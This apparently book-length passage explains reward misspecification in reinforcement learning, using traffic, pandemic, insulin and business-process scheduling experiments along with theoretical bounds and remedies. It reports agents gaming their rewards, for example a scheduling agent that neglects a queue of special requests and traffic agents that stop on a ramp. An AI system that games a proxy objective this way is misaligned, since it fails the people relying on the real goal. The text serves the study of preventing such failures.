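A three-state problem shows that a small reward error can lead to a large loss, but not whether agents in more realistic settings run into such errors. By 2022 researchers had collected many anecdotes of reward hacking but had done few systematic studies of it. Pan and colleagues tested their nine pairs of engineered and true rewards across four simulations and varied how capable the agents were.

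In the traffic simulation, the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to two and then one. The pandemic simulation models a population based on Austin, Texas. It has five levels of restrictions, and each day the agent raises, lowers or keeps the current level. In the third simulation, the agent gives insulin every five minutes to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is *Riverraid*, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river.

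Pan and colleagues sort reward errors into three kinds. In an error of weight, the reward function includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance, for example by penalising hard acceleration too little. In an error of concept, it measures the wrong thing, such as average velocity instead of commuting time. In an error of scope, it measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

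| Simulation | Engineered reward | Kind of error | True reward fell | Abrupt shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses velocity instead of commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures velocity only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Counts health costs too little | Weight | No | No |
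| Pandemic | Ignores political costs | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| *Riverraid* | Counts smooth movement too little | Weight | No | No |
| *Riverraid* | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Only one of the four weighting errors did harm, compared with three of the four conceptual errors. With so few cases, this only hints that conceptual errors are more harmful. Pan and colleagues also chose the rewards by hand, so the fact that five out of nine did harm is not an estimate of how often engineered rewards fail.

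The researchers mainly measured capability by the size of the neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. Larger networks generally earned a higher engineered reward and a lower true reward. The researchers then tried three other measures. In *Riverraid*, longer training improved both rewards at first and then lowered the true one. This happened even though the table lists the engineered reward used there, which gives too little weight to smooth movement, as harmless. In the traffic simulation, they varied how coarsely they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration. Finer control left the engineered reward about the same and reduced the true reward. In the pandemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly.

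In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a certain network size because the agent switched to different behaviour. In one case, it went from merging slowly to stopping on the ramp. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks learned to impose restrictions early, before many people were in intensive care. This kept both the number of patients and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward includes a political penalty for strict rules when the public sees little sign of illness.

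The three-state example suggests why such a drop can be sudden. An agent that has not discovered that it can stay at the means appears to perform well, with an average true reward of 0.97. Its record shows no sign of the problem, because the engineered and true rewards match for everything it has done except the occasional day of preparation. Once it discovers that staying at the means earns more engineered reward, further training drives its average true reward towards −1.

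Since past performance gives little warning, Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Across five tasks, the three detectors they report in detail scored between 45 and 89 per cent, and each fell below 60 per cent on at least one task.

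Some of these losses depend heavily on what the researchers chose as the true reward. Many people would prefer the larger network's pandemic policy, for example. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because their true reward is the expected cost to a patient with little money, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. *Correlated Proxies* reuses the simulation but makes health the true reward and has the engineered reward put saving money on insulin first. The experiments are good evidence that optimising one quantity can damage another, but weaker evidence about which damage people would mind.

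### Correlation is not enough

To check whether these failures happened only because the engineered rewards were obviously bad, Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between engineered and true reward over 30 runs of a policy, both early in training and at its best engineered score. The correlation was lower for the trained policies but usually still strongly positive, even where the true reward had fallen. It was negative only for the velocity-based reward in the merging problem.

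*Correlated Proxies* suggests that small reward errors can lead to large losses because designers write rewards to fit the typical behaviour they imagine. Among human drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation doesn't show what happens if a car does. The paper therefore requires an engineered reward to correlate with the true reward under some existing "base" policy, and defines reward hacking as optimisation that produces a policy worse than the base policy.

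The paper also gives a lower limit on the change in true reward. Let c be the correlation under the base policy, and measure changes in each reward in standard deviations under that policy. Then

change in true reward ≥ (change in engineered reward − √((1 − c²)χ²)) / c

where χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from those of the base policy. It is zero if they are the same and large if the new policy spends much of its time where the base policy rarely goes. With a correlation of 0.9, an engineered gain of 1 standard deviation guarantees a true gain of 0.43 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 9, the formula allows a true loss of 0.34.

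Even a correlation close to 1 can allow a large loss. In the three-state example, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.998 when the base policy is to always move. But an agent that stays at the means spends all its time in a state that the base policy visits on one day in 102, so χ², computed over states, is 101. The formula then allows a loss of up to 1.97 per day, which equals the actual loss.

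The natural remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty for departing from the base policy. *Correlated Proxies* tests this in several simulations, including three from Pan and colleagues. Each figure below is the median true reward across five training runs. All are negative because they count costs, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on engineered reward | The same, with a penalty | Trained on true reward |
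|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Without the penalty, the traffic agent did about 25 times as badly as the base policy. With the penalty, the traffic and insulin agents achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, but the pandemic agent achieved only about a ninth. These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess the strength, although the χ² penalty worked reasonably well over a range of strengths.

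The effect of a penalty also depends on what it measures. Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probabilities of individual actions. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy by that measure, but the shortfalls add up and the patient's blood sugar ends far outside the healthy range. This kind of penalty brought no real improvement over the base policy in the insulin and pandemic simulations. The penalty in the table takes into account the states that the agent reaches as well as its actions.

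### Stopping early

Another remedy is to stop training before the true reward starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues work out when to stop, using the same picture of policies as points and rewards as directions. Training moves the policy in the direction of the engineered reward. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, both rewards rise at first. Eventually the policy reaches the edge of what is possible and has to move along it, which may lower the true reward. As training continues, the engineered reward also rises less for each unit of distance the policy moves, and this slowing can serve as a warning.

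Their rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. Training stops when the engineered return is rising so slowly that some reward within that angle could be falling. In their experiments on small decision problems, the rule prevented every drop in true reward, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. This loss occurred because the rule guards against every reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising. If the designer underestimates the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

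*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the same trade-off for extremely capable agents that care only about outcomes. It gives a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences an engineered reward must contain before it is safe to maximise. The limit is the product of two factors. The first grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The second is 1 divided by the probability that the agent can bring about the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. This second factor arises because a reward that identifies one good outcome is of little use if that outcome turns out to be impossible, so the reward must also rank the alternatives correctly.

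Suppose an acceptable result scores at least 0.5, maximising an arbitrary reward scores about 0.01 (counting half a standard deviation), and even the most attainable outcome is possible only one time in a million. The formula then requires at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger problems, such as software that runs an energy grid, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes. Their first theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes, but still treats the groups as unrelated. The problem of assigning cases to clerks is much more orderly, because similar schedules have similar cycle times.

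A more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or about people's preferences. It assumes that some of these policies are better than others. However little information about preferences is available, some engineered reward containing no more than that amount, optimised to some degree, will produce an agent that does better than those starting policies on average. The proof establishes only that such a combination exists, so it doesn't tell designers when to stop optimising a reward they have already written.

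## Engineered rewards for shortening business processes

Pan and colleagues' nine rewards came from simulations with little in common, so it is hard to tell why some did harm and others did not. Business processes allow a closer comparison because researchers have tried three engineered rewards for the same objective, a short mean cycle time, in the same six processes. These processes are small enough for a computer to calculate the best policy.

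### Six small offices

Middelhuis and colleagues designed the six processes for their 2023 study and used them again in 2025. Each process has two activities and two employees. Cases arrive at random, one every two time units on average, and employees take a random amount of time to complete each task.

Whenever a free employee could start a waiting task, the simulation pauses for a decision. The agent either assigns an employee to an activity or postpones. If it makes an assignment, it decides again, until no more assignments are possible. If it postpones, the simulation continues until another task is waiting or another employee is free. The agent's inputs describe queues and employees, but not how long a particular case has waited or which activities it has already been through.

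| Process | Main feature | A sensible policy |
|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | Employees are often free | Choose the faster employee, sometimes after a wait |
| High utilisation | Cases spend most of their time in queues | Give tasks to whoever does them fastest |
| Slow server | One employee is very slow at one activity | Avoid that assignment, even if the employee sits idle |
| Slow downstream | The second activity takes longer than the first | Finish cases before starting new ones |
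| N-network | Each case needs one of two activities, and only one employee can do both | Keep that employee for the activity nobody else can do |
| Parallel | Each case needs both activities, in any order | Complete half-finished cases first |

The slow server process shows why the agent needs the option to postpone. In the final version of the 2023 study, the trained agent had a mean cycle time of 11.5 time units in this process, compared with 26.6 for a rule that always starts the task with the shortest expected duration. That rule never leaves an employee idle when there is work they could do.

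The conference paper *A Rollout-Based Algorithm and Reward Function for Resource Allocation in Business Processes* (2025) compared the three engineered rewards with a fourth, exact one. Middelhuis and colleagues trained PPO agents with each reward in each process. All three engineered rewards are zero until a case is finished, when the agent receives 1, −CT or 1/(1 + CT), depending on the reward, where CT is the cycle time. The discount factor was 0.999 per decision. To find the best policy, the researchers ran value iteration on a version of each process with queues of at most 100 cases. They then measured the optimality gap, the percentage by which the agent's mean cycle time exceeded the best policy's.

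### One point for each finished case

The simplest of the three rewards suited an earlier objective. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation in Business Processes*, Żbikowski, Ostapowicz and Gawrysiak (2023) wanted to finish as many cases as possible in a fixed period. Their agent assigned three employees to the tasks of two processes and received 1 point per finished case. With no discount, its return equalled the number of cases finished, so the reward matched the objective exactly.

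Their results still varied widely. Over 30 training runs with episodes of 400 steps, the best agents finished up to 20 cases and the worst almost none. Since the reward matched the objective, most of that spread must be a learning gap. Keeping the best version from each run helped, and those agents finished a median of about 14 cases, against 11.5 for first-in-first-out, which always serves the case that arrived earliest. In longer tests of 5,000 steps, the best agent finished an average of 210 cases, against 146 for first-in-first-out.

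The same reward is nearly useless for minimizing mean cycle time. Each episode in the 2025 study ends when all 2,500 cases are complete, so without a discount, every policy that finishes the work earns 2,500 points, whether the cases take 6 time units each or 600.

Discounting breaks some of these ties, because points earned sooner count for more. But the discount applies per decision, whether decisions are minutes or days apart. The clerk with a 2-hour case and a 6-hour case earns 1 + 0.999 = 1.999 points in either order, because each decision leads to one finished case. Yet the mean cycle time is 5 hours if the shorter case goes first and 7 hours if the longer one does.

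Counting decisions instead of hours also penalises postponing. Suppose every second decision finishes a case and much work remains. The discounted return is then about 500 points, and one extra decision reduces it by 0.1 per cent, or half a point. Giving a task to a very slow employee adds no decisions, so it does not reduce the return. The reward is therefore misspecified for the slow server process, because it favours this assignment, which a good policy avoids.

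The reward's design is probably not the only reason that the PPO agents trained with it did not beat random assignment, with optimality gaps that included 866, 1,384 and 1,940 per cent. The discounted reward favours finishing cases over starting new ones, which is often sensible, and an agent that followed it perfectly would probably have done better in some of the processes. However, a single decision changes the return so little that random variation in arrivals and task durations can easily hide the difference. The reward's design and the difficulty of learning from it both seem to have contributed to the loss, but the cycle times alone cannot show how much each contributed.

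### Minus the cycle time

Subtracting each case's cycle time seems the obvious correction. In *Reinforcement learning based resource allocation in business process management*, Huang, van der Aalst and colleagues had already tried to shorten flow times (another name for cycle times) with a method that stored action values in a table. Middelhuis and colleagues implemented that method for the 2023 study, but it did not reach a competitive policy in any of their processes.

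Leaving the algorithm aside, the summed reward is correct. If 2,500 cases finish and there is no discount, the return is −2,500 times the mean cycle time. The clerk's two orders earn −10 and −14, so the reward ranks them correctly and gives the right difference between them. Among policies that finish every case, this reward is exact and its specification gap is zero.

Yet PPO did even worse with this reward than with 1 point per case. The agents again failed to beat random assignment, and their gaps included 4,822 and 7,235 per cent. The cause must be the discount, the possibility of never finishing, or the training itself, all of which the undiscounted sum leaves out.

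As a rough example that does not come from the study, suppose each decision step takes one time unit and a case could finish now with a cycle time of 10. If the agent postpones finishing it, the cycle time grows by 1 per step, but the discount shrinks the penalty.

| Steps postponed | Cycle time | Discounted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 371 |
| 5,000 | 5,010 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 10,010 | 0.45 |

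Postponing for 10,000 steps makes the cycle time a thousand times longer and cuts the penalty by more than 95 per cent. The reward was exact without the discount, but with it, the reward gives a higher return for an absurdly long delay than for finishing at once. Only extreme delays have this effect. Delays between 1 step and about 6,470 steps bring a larger penalty than finishing at once, and a delay of around 1,000 steps brings the largest. An episode with two activities per case needs only 5,000 assignments, so an agent would have to postpone thousands of times before the delay reduced its penalty.

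An agent can avoid penalties more simply by never completing a case. Its return of zero is then higher than that of any agent that does the work, even without a discount. A designer can prevent this by penalizing unfinished cases at the end of the episode or by making endless postponement impossible. Middelhuis and colleagues took a similar precaution when they evaluated policies in the 2023 study. They stopped each simulation after 5,000 time units and included the unfinished cases in the average, because a policy that always postponed would otherwise have had a mean cycle time of zero. This precaution applies only to the evaluation and does not change the reward during training.

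Middelhuis and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned to avoid completing cases because they received only penalties. The results partly fit this explanation, since an agent with a gap of 7,235 per cent delayed its cases badly but did not hold them all until the last one arrived. The longest optimal mean cycle time in the six processes is 18.0 time units, so a gap of that size corresponds to a mean of at most about 1,320. The 2,500 cases take about 5,000 time units to arrive, and holding all of them until the last arrival would give a mean of at least 2,500.

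Delays this long are bad even under the agent's own reward. At one time unit per step, a cycle time of 1,320 gives a discounted penalty of about 350, far more than 10 or 18. Most of this loss therefore probably arose because the agents failed to learn that finishing a case now avoids a larger penalty later, not because they exploited the discount. Learning this requires connecting a postponement with a penalty that may be hundreds of decisions away.

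### The inverse of the cycle time

The reward in the 2023 study was 1/(1 + CT), where CT is a case's cycle time. Middelhuis and colleagues inverted the cycle time so that quick cases would earn more, and added 1 to the denominator so that very short cycle times would not produce enormous rewards. Because finishing a case always earns something, the agent no longer has an incentive to leave cases unfinished.

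For a single case, the inverse ranks cycle times correctly. The trouble starts when the agent adds up several cases. Suppose one policy finishes two cases with cycle times of 1 and 10, and another finishes both with a cycle time of 5. Their returns, ignoring the discount, are

1/2 + 1/11 = 13/22 ≈ 0.59

1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 ≈ 0.33

The first policy earns nearly twice as much, although its mean cycle time is 5.5 and the other's is 5.

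This happens because the reward curve is convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening out. Shortening a case from 2 time units to 1 adds 0.167 to the return, while shortening one from 10 to 9 adds only 0.009, and from 100 to 99 only 0.0001. All three changes lower the mean cycle time by the same amount. An agent can therefore raise its return by making quick cases quicker at the expense of slow ones, and the longer a case has waited, the less return the agent loses by delaying it further. For a given mean cycle time, the return is lowest when all the cycle times are equal.

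In the first version of the 2023 study, Middelhuis and colleagues warned that the reward might favour finishing one case quickly while delaying others, which would increase the average completion time.

Whether an agent can act on this preference depends on the process. The agent chooses an employee and an activity without knowing how old individual cases are. If all cases go through the same two activities, it has limited means of favouring some over others. When different kinds of case wait in separate queues, it can favour one kind by neglecting another kind's queue.

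### The neglected queue

The N-network has separate queues of this kind. Half the cases need one activity and half need the other. We can call these cases routine and special requests. Both employees can handle routine requests, but only one is authorized to handle special ones.

Middelhuis and colleagues found that the agent learned to serve only the routine requests. When only special requests were waiting, it postponed them, which kept the authorised employee free for the next routine case. The agent completed routine requests quickly and earned high rewards, while the queue of special requests kept growing.

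In the 2025 comparison, an agent trained with the same reward had an optimality gap of 34,440 per cent in this process. The best policy's mean cycle time was 5.8, so the agent's was about 2,000. That is roughly the mean expected if half the cases waited for most of the 5,000 time units during which new cases were arriving. First-in-first-out, which needs no training, had a gap of 1.4 per cent, and random assignment had one of 12 per cent.

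Middelhuis and colleagues describe this as hacking the reward function, and the convex curve clearly encourages it. It is less clear that neglecting special requests maximizes the reward. The policy with a mean cycle time of 5.8 earns an average of at least 1/6.8, or 0.147, per case, because for a given mean a convex curve gives its lowest average when all cycle times are equal. An agent that leaves half the cases until the end earns almost nothing for them. Discounting aside, it earns more overall only if its routine requests average more than 0.294, twice the first policy's minimum. If they all took equally long, each would have to finish within 2.4 time units. Cycle times vary, which raises the average reward of both policies, so this rough check doesn't settle the matter. It does show that the agent loses reward on the requests it neglects, even under the engineered function.

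The agent could also have learned to neglect special requests even if neglect was not the best policy. An untrained agent makes poor choices and may build up a backlog of special requests. Suppose the office serves the oldest request first. A special request that has waited 1,000 time units earns a reward of 0.001, while a routine request that takes 3 earns 0.25. Until the backlog is gone, each special request earns almost nothing and keeps the authorised employee busy. An agent that learns from small changes to its policy may never clear the backlog and discover that serving new special requests earns much more.

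The shape of the reward may matter. In the 2023 study, Middelhuis and colleagues also tested the method of Żbikowski and colleagues, which gives 1 point for every finished case, regardless of its age. In the N-network, this method had a mean cycle time of 6.7, too low for half the requests to have been waiting indefinitely. But it also used a different learning algorithm, and in four of the other processes it got stuck choosing impossible assignments.

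### Charging the agent for postponing

Middelhuis and colleagues responded to the neglected queue by subtracting 0.1 from the reward each time the agent postponed. This penalty is large relative to the reward for a case. A case with a cycle time of 9 earns exactly 0.1, so one postponement cancels it. Two postponements subtract more than the agent earns for a case with the optimal average cycle time of 5.8.

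The penalty discourages the agent from ignoring a waiting special request, even a very old one, but it also applies when postponing is sensible. In the N-network, a good policy sometimes keeps the authorised employee free for special requests instead of assigning a routine one. In the slow server process, waiting for the faster employee can be the right decision, and a penalty there might have discouraged a good policy. The researchers used the penalty only in the N-network. It is not potential-based shaping, so it may change the ranking of policies.

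The two versions of the 2023 study report different results with the same penalty:

| Policy in the N-network | Mean cycle time, first version | Mean cycle time, final version |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with 1/(1 + CT) and a penalty of 0.1 | 5.9 | 6.8 |
| First-in-first-out | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Random assignment | 6.5 | 6.5 |

With the penalty, the agent matched first-in-first-out in the first version but did worse than random assignment in the final version, although the neglected queue no longer grew out of control. The results for the two simple rules hardly changed, so the simulated office was probably the same. The reward was identical, so unless the researchers changed something else in the set-up, the difference of 0.9 time units comes from training. The result of 5.9 also shows that the agent could learn a good policy, but that policy may not have been the best one for the penalised reward,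 so a specification gap may remain.

The final version also tested arrivals that rise and fall in a regular pattern. With these arrivals, the agent's mean cycle time in the N-network was 18.4, compared with 12.9 for first-in-first-out and 15.7 for random assignment. Telling the agent where it was in the pattern helped considerably in some other processes, but the mean in the N-network stayed at 18.4, so missing information about arrivals was not the main problem there.

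### When the engineered reward worked

The N-network makes 1/(1 + CT) look hopeless, but elsewhere it was by far the best of the three engineered rewards. These are the optimality gaps from the 2025 study, in per cent:

| Process | Best mean cycle time | PPO with 1/(1 + CT) | First-in-first-out | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | 5.7 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| High utilisation | 18.0 | 10 | 49 | 101 |
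| Slow server | 11.7 | 2 | 59 | 95 |
| Slow downstream | 10.1 | 0 | −0.5 | 15 |
| N-network | 5.8 | 34,440 | 1 | 12 |
| Parallel | 9.7 | 15 | −3 | 16 |

The agent's performance did not differ statistically significantly from the optimum in the slow server and slow downstream processes. The 2 per cent gap in the low-utilisation process was significant because cycle times vary less there, which makes the measurement more precise.

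In the slow downstream process, the two employees work equally fast, so only the choice of the next activity matters. The second activity finishes the case, and the best policy is to do it whenever possible. That activity also brings the reward, so an agent seeking quick rewards follows the best policy. But a total loss of zero does not prove that the specification gap is zero, because a negative learning gap could cancel it.

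The losses of 10 and 15 per cent are harder to classify. In the high-utilisation process, cases wait in long queues, and the agent may be letting some cases run slowly so that others finish quickly, which the convex curve rewards. It may equally have failed to learn the best response to long queues.

In the parallel process, the agent cannot tell which cases are half finished, but this does not explain its 15 per cent loss, because the benchmark policy uses the same limited information. First-in-first-out, which follows individual cases, does slightly but not significantly better than the benchmark. The doctoral thesis *Resource Allocation in Business Processes with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later gave agents the history of each case. In four processes where that history matters, these agents did 19.5 per cent better on average than agents without it, which suggests that some poor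 results call for better information rather than a different reward.

The comparison between the three rewards was also not quite even, because the 2025 study reused training settings for the other two engineered rewards that Middelhuis and colleagues had chosen in the 2023 study using 1/(1 + CT) in a larger process. Rewards of 1/(1 + CT) lie between 0 and 1, while −CT can fall to minus several thousand, so settings that suit one may not suit the other. Better settings might have narrowed the learning gap for −CT, but they could not have made a reward of 1 point per case distinguish between the clerk's two orders. *A Rollout-Based Algorithm and Reward Function for Resource Allocation in Business Processes* attributes the poor results both to rewards that do not match the objective and to algorithms that do not suit processes with constantly changing workloads.

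### Longer processes

The convex reward did better in larger processes, even though these contained the N-network. For the 2023 study, Middelhuis and colleagues linked the six small processes in three ways: in order, in reverse order and in parallel. With steady arrivals, the agent's mean cycle time was 12.7 per cent lower on average than that of the best competing rule. The thesis reports an advantage of 45 per cent in a simulation of a real business process.

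One possible reason for the improvement is that, under the same reward function, the agent can gain less by neglecting special requests when the six processes follow one another. To make up for abandoning one case, it has to double its reward for another, which means halving 1 + CT. In the N-network alone, a case with a cycle time of 5.8 would have to finish in 2.4. In the six-process sequence, the mean cycle time is about 65, of which the N-network accounts for perhaps 6. Even if a case spent no time there, its cycle time would fall only to about 59, far from the 32 needed to double the reward. The agent would therefore lose much more reward by neglecting special requests than it could gain.

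Researchers could measure at least part of the specification gaps in the six small processes. For 1 point per case, they could repeat the value iteration with that reward and measure the cycle times under the resulting optimal policy. For 1/(1 + CT), the calculation would have to track the age of every waiting case, which makes the number of states enormous. For the N-network, it would take less computation to compare the engineered return of first-in-first-out with the agent's. If first-in-first-out has the higher return, the agent has missed a policy that is better by both measures, and neglecting the special requests was a failure of training. If the agent's return is higher, the reward ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

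## Rewards that add up to the objective

All three engineered rewards for the six small offices arrive as a lump sum when a case is finished. The fourth reward in that comparison is a running charge. Middelhuis and colleagues define it as

r = −|C| × (t′ − t)

where |C| is the number of cases in the office, and t and t′ are the times of the current decision and the next one. If three cases are present and the next decision comes eight time units later, the agent receives −24. A case counts from its arrival to its completion, whether it is waiting or an employee is working on it.

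### Splitting a total into steps

Over a whole episode, these charges add up to the sum of the cycle times. For the clerk with a 2-hour case and a 6-hour case, the figures are:

| Schedule | Running charges | Cycle times |
|---|---|---|
| Short case first | 2 cases × 2 hours + 1 case × 6 hours = 4 + 6 = 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| Long case first | 2 cases × 6 hours + 1 case × 2 hours = 12 + 2 = 14 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
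| Idle for an hour, then short case first | 2 cases × 3 hours + 1 case × 6 hours = 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

The totals agree because they count the same hours in a different order. Suppose a chart has a row for each case, a column for each hour, and a tick wherever a case is in the office. The number of ticks in a row is that case's cycle time, and the number in a column is how many cases are present in that hour, which is the agent's penalty for the hour.

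This argument works for any number of employees and any pattern of arrivals, provided that every case leaves before the episode ends and the number of cases stays the same between decisions. The simulated offices meet the second condition because every arrival and every completed task starts a new decision step. If an agent decided at fixed intervals instead, the designer would have to add up the penalty within each interval.

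The reward is exact when each episode has a fixed number of cases and rewards are not discounted, so Middelhuis and colleagues set γ to 1 when using it.

Without a discount, subtracting each case's cycle time when it finishes gives the same total as subtracting 1 per time unit for each case in the office. The two rewards differ only in timing, and potential-based shaping converts the first into the second by adding each change in a potential to the reward. The potential here is minus the combined age of all cases in the office. As time passes, it falls by 1 per time unit for each case, which supplies the running penalty. When a case finishes, its age drops out of the sum and the potential rises by its cycle time, which cancels the lump-sum penalty. The office is empty at the start and the end, so the potential is zero at both and the ranking of policies stays the same.

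The running penalty gives the agent feedback at every step. The agent also can't avoid the penalty by abandoning a case, because it loses 1 point per time unit for as long as the case is unfinished.

### Other totals

*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) used rewards of this kind for DeepRM, an agent that schedules jobs on a simulated computing cluster. The main objective was to minimize the average slowdown. A job's slowdown is the time it spends in the system divided by the time it needs to run, so a 2-hour job that finishes 8 hours after it arrives has a slowdown of 4.

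Each hour in the system adds 1/T to the slowdown of a job that needs T hours, so the agent's penalty is 1/T per hour for every job present. The clerk's penalty would be 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 per hour while both cases are in the office. The total penalty would be 2 × 2/3 + 6 × 1/6 = 2.33 with the short case first and 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 5 with the long case first. Each total equals the sum of the two slowdowns in that order.

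Mao and colleagues also give a step-by-step penalty for the makespan, which is 1 point per time step while any job is unfinished. A designer who wants a short makespan therefore doesn't have to choose between a single reward at the end and an approximation based on idle machines.

For average completion time, they charge the agent for the number of unfinished jobs at each time step. They trained one agent with this reward and one with the slowdown reward, then compared both with fixed rules on a cluster that received 130 per cent of the work it could handle:

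| Scheduler | Average slowdown | Average completion time (time steps) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRM trained for slowdown | 2.81 | 17.55 |
| DeepRM trained for completion time | 4.16 | 15.08 |
| Rule that balances short jobs and tight packing | 4.59 | 16.25 |
| Shortest job first | 4.89 | 16.59 |

Each agent did best on the objective it was trained for. The agent trained for slowdown had a longer average completion time than either rule, so a reward that exactly matches one objective can poorly approximate another.

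Neither reward penalises idle capacity, so DeepRM could hold back a job even when it would have fitted. In a test at 110 per cent load, it did so in 23.4 per cent of the time steps. It nearly always held back large jobs, which left room for small ones that had not yet arrived.

### From a sum to an average

An office that never closes has no final total, so its manager would judge it by a long-run average. Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, connects two such averages:

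average number of cases present = arrival rate × average cycle time

If the arrival rate is fixed, an agent that minimises the average number of cases in the office also minimises the mean cycle time. In the N-network, one case arrives every two time units, so the best mean cycle time of 5.8 corresponds to an average of 2.9 cases.

Middelhuis and colleagues mention only one condition, a constant arrival rate. The law also requires the long-run averages to exist, and they do not if the queue keeps growing. Arrivals need not be regular, but if their average rate depends on the policy, policies can rank differently on the two averages.

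A finite episode can easily violate this last condition. When the clerk does the short case first, the office contains 10/8 = 1.25 cases on average over eight hours. If the clerk instead rests for eight hours between the two cases, the cycle times become 2 and 16 hours, and their mean rises from 5 to 9. But the average number of cases falls to 18/16 = 1.125, because the longer episode halves the arrival rate, from two cases in 8 hours to two in 16. The sum of the charges still ranks the two schedules correctly, since it rises from 10 to 18. A sum therefore suits a fixed batch of cases, while an average suits a steady stream whose rate the agent can't affect.

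*Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) trains a scheduler called Decima for such a stream. Each job consists of stages, some of which need the results of others. At each decision, the agent picks a stage to run and limits how many processing slots that stage's job may occupy. The reward is minus the number of jobs in the system times the time since the last action, the same formula that Middelhuis and colleagues later used for offices. Decima minimises the average penalty per unit of time, which by Little's law leads to a short average completion time.

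The reward worked well on a real cluster of 25 machines. For batches of 20 jobs, Decima's average job completion time was 21 per cent lower than that of the best hand-tuned rule. For a stream of 1,000 jobs, it was 29 per cent lower than that of the only rule that could keep up with the arrivals.

### How a discount breaks the equality

A discount factor below 1 gives less weight to later waiting. At 0.999 per decision, the agent would accept almost two extra hours of waiting about 690 decisions later to save one hour now.

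The discount also caps the penalty for abandoning a case. If each step takes one time unit, a case that stays in the office forever incurs a penalty of 1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1,000 points. The running charge still works better under a discount than the lump sum does, because each further step of delay adds to the penalty, so a longer delay always carries a larger penalty.

*Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the policy with the best discounted return has the worst possible total return. The agent can finish in two steps, losing 1 point on each, or go back and forth between two states forever. Each round trip loses 1 point on the way out and earns the discount factor γ on the way back. Without discounting, the agent loses 1 − γ per round trip, so its losses grow without limit.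 With discounting, going back and forth forever has a return of −1, while finishing has a return of −1 − γ.

The example works for every discount factor γ below 1, but only because the reward for returning changes with γ. If that reward stays at 0.9, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes finishing the better choice. Yin and colleagues also derive a bound on the loss in total return. One of its terms grows with the length of the longest episode and with 1 − γ, and better training cannot reduce it. A designer who must discount should therefore move γ closer to 1 as episodes get longer.

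### The end of the episode

Stopping the simulation at a fixed time can also change which policy is best. Suppose a 6-hour case is waiting, and the clerk knows that a 2-hour case will arrive in 3 hours. The clerk can start the long case now or stay free for the short one. The table compares the full cycle times with the penalty an agent would receive if the episode ended after 6 hours.

| Policy | Sum of cycle times | Running charge up to hour 6 | Lump sums paid by hour 6 |
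|---|---|---|---|
| Start the long case at once | 6 + 5 = 11 | 9 | 6 |
| Wait and do the short case first | 2 + 11 = 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Do nothing | No limit | 9 | 0 |

Starting the long case immediately gives a lower sum of cycle times, but waiting gives a lower running penalty. The agent that waits still has five hours of work left on the long case when the episode ends, and the penalty includes none of those hours. Giving the penalty in lump sums makes the problem worse, because doing nothing then incurs no penalty.

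Adding the missing time restores the equality. The first policy leaves a case that needs 2 more hours, and 9 + 2 = 11. The second leaves one that needs 5 more, and 8 + 5 = 13. Middelhuis and colleagues avoid the problem by running each episode until all the cases are complete. In a continuous stream, the system may never be empty, so the designer has to end the episode at some point.

Mao and colleagues had another reason to end Decima's training episodes early. An untrained scheduler can't keep up with arriving jobs, so a long queue builds up in almost every episode. Continuing the simulation would waste training time on situations that a reasonable policy would never face. The researchers therefore started with short episodes and lengthened them as the agent improved.

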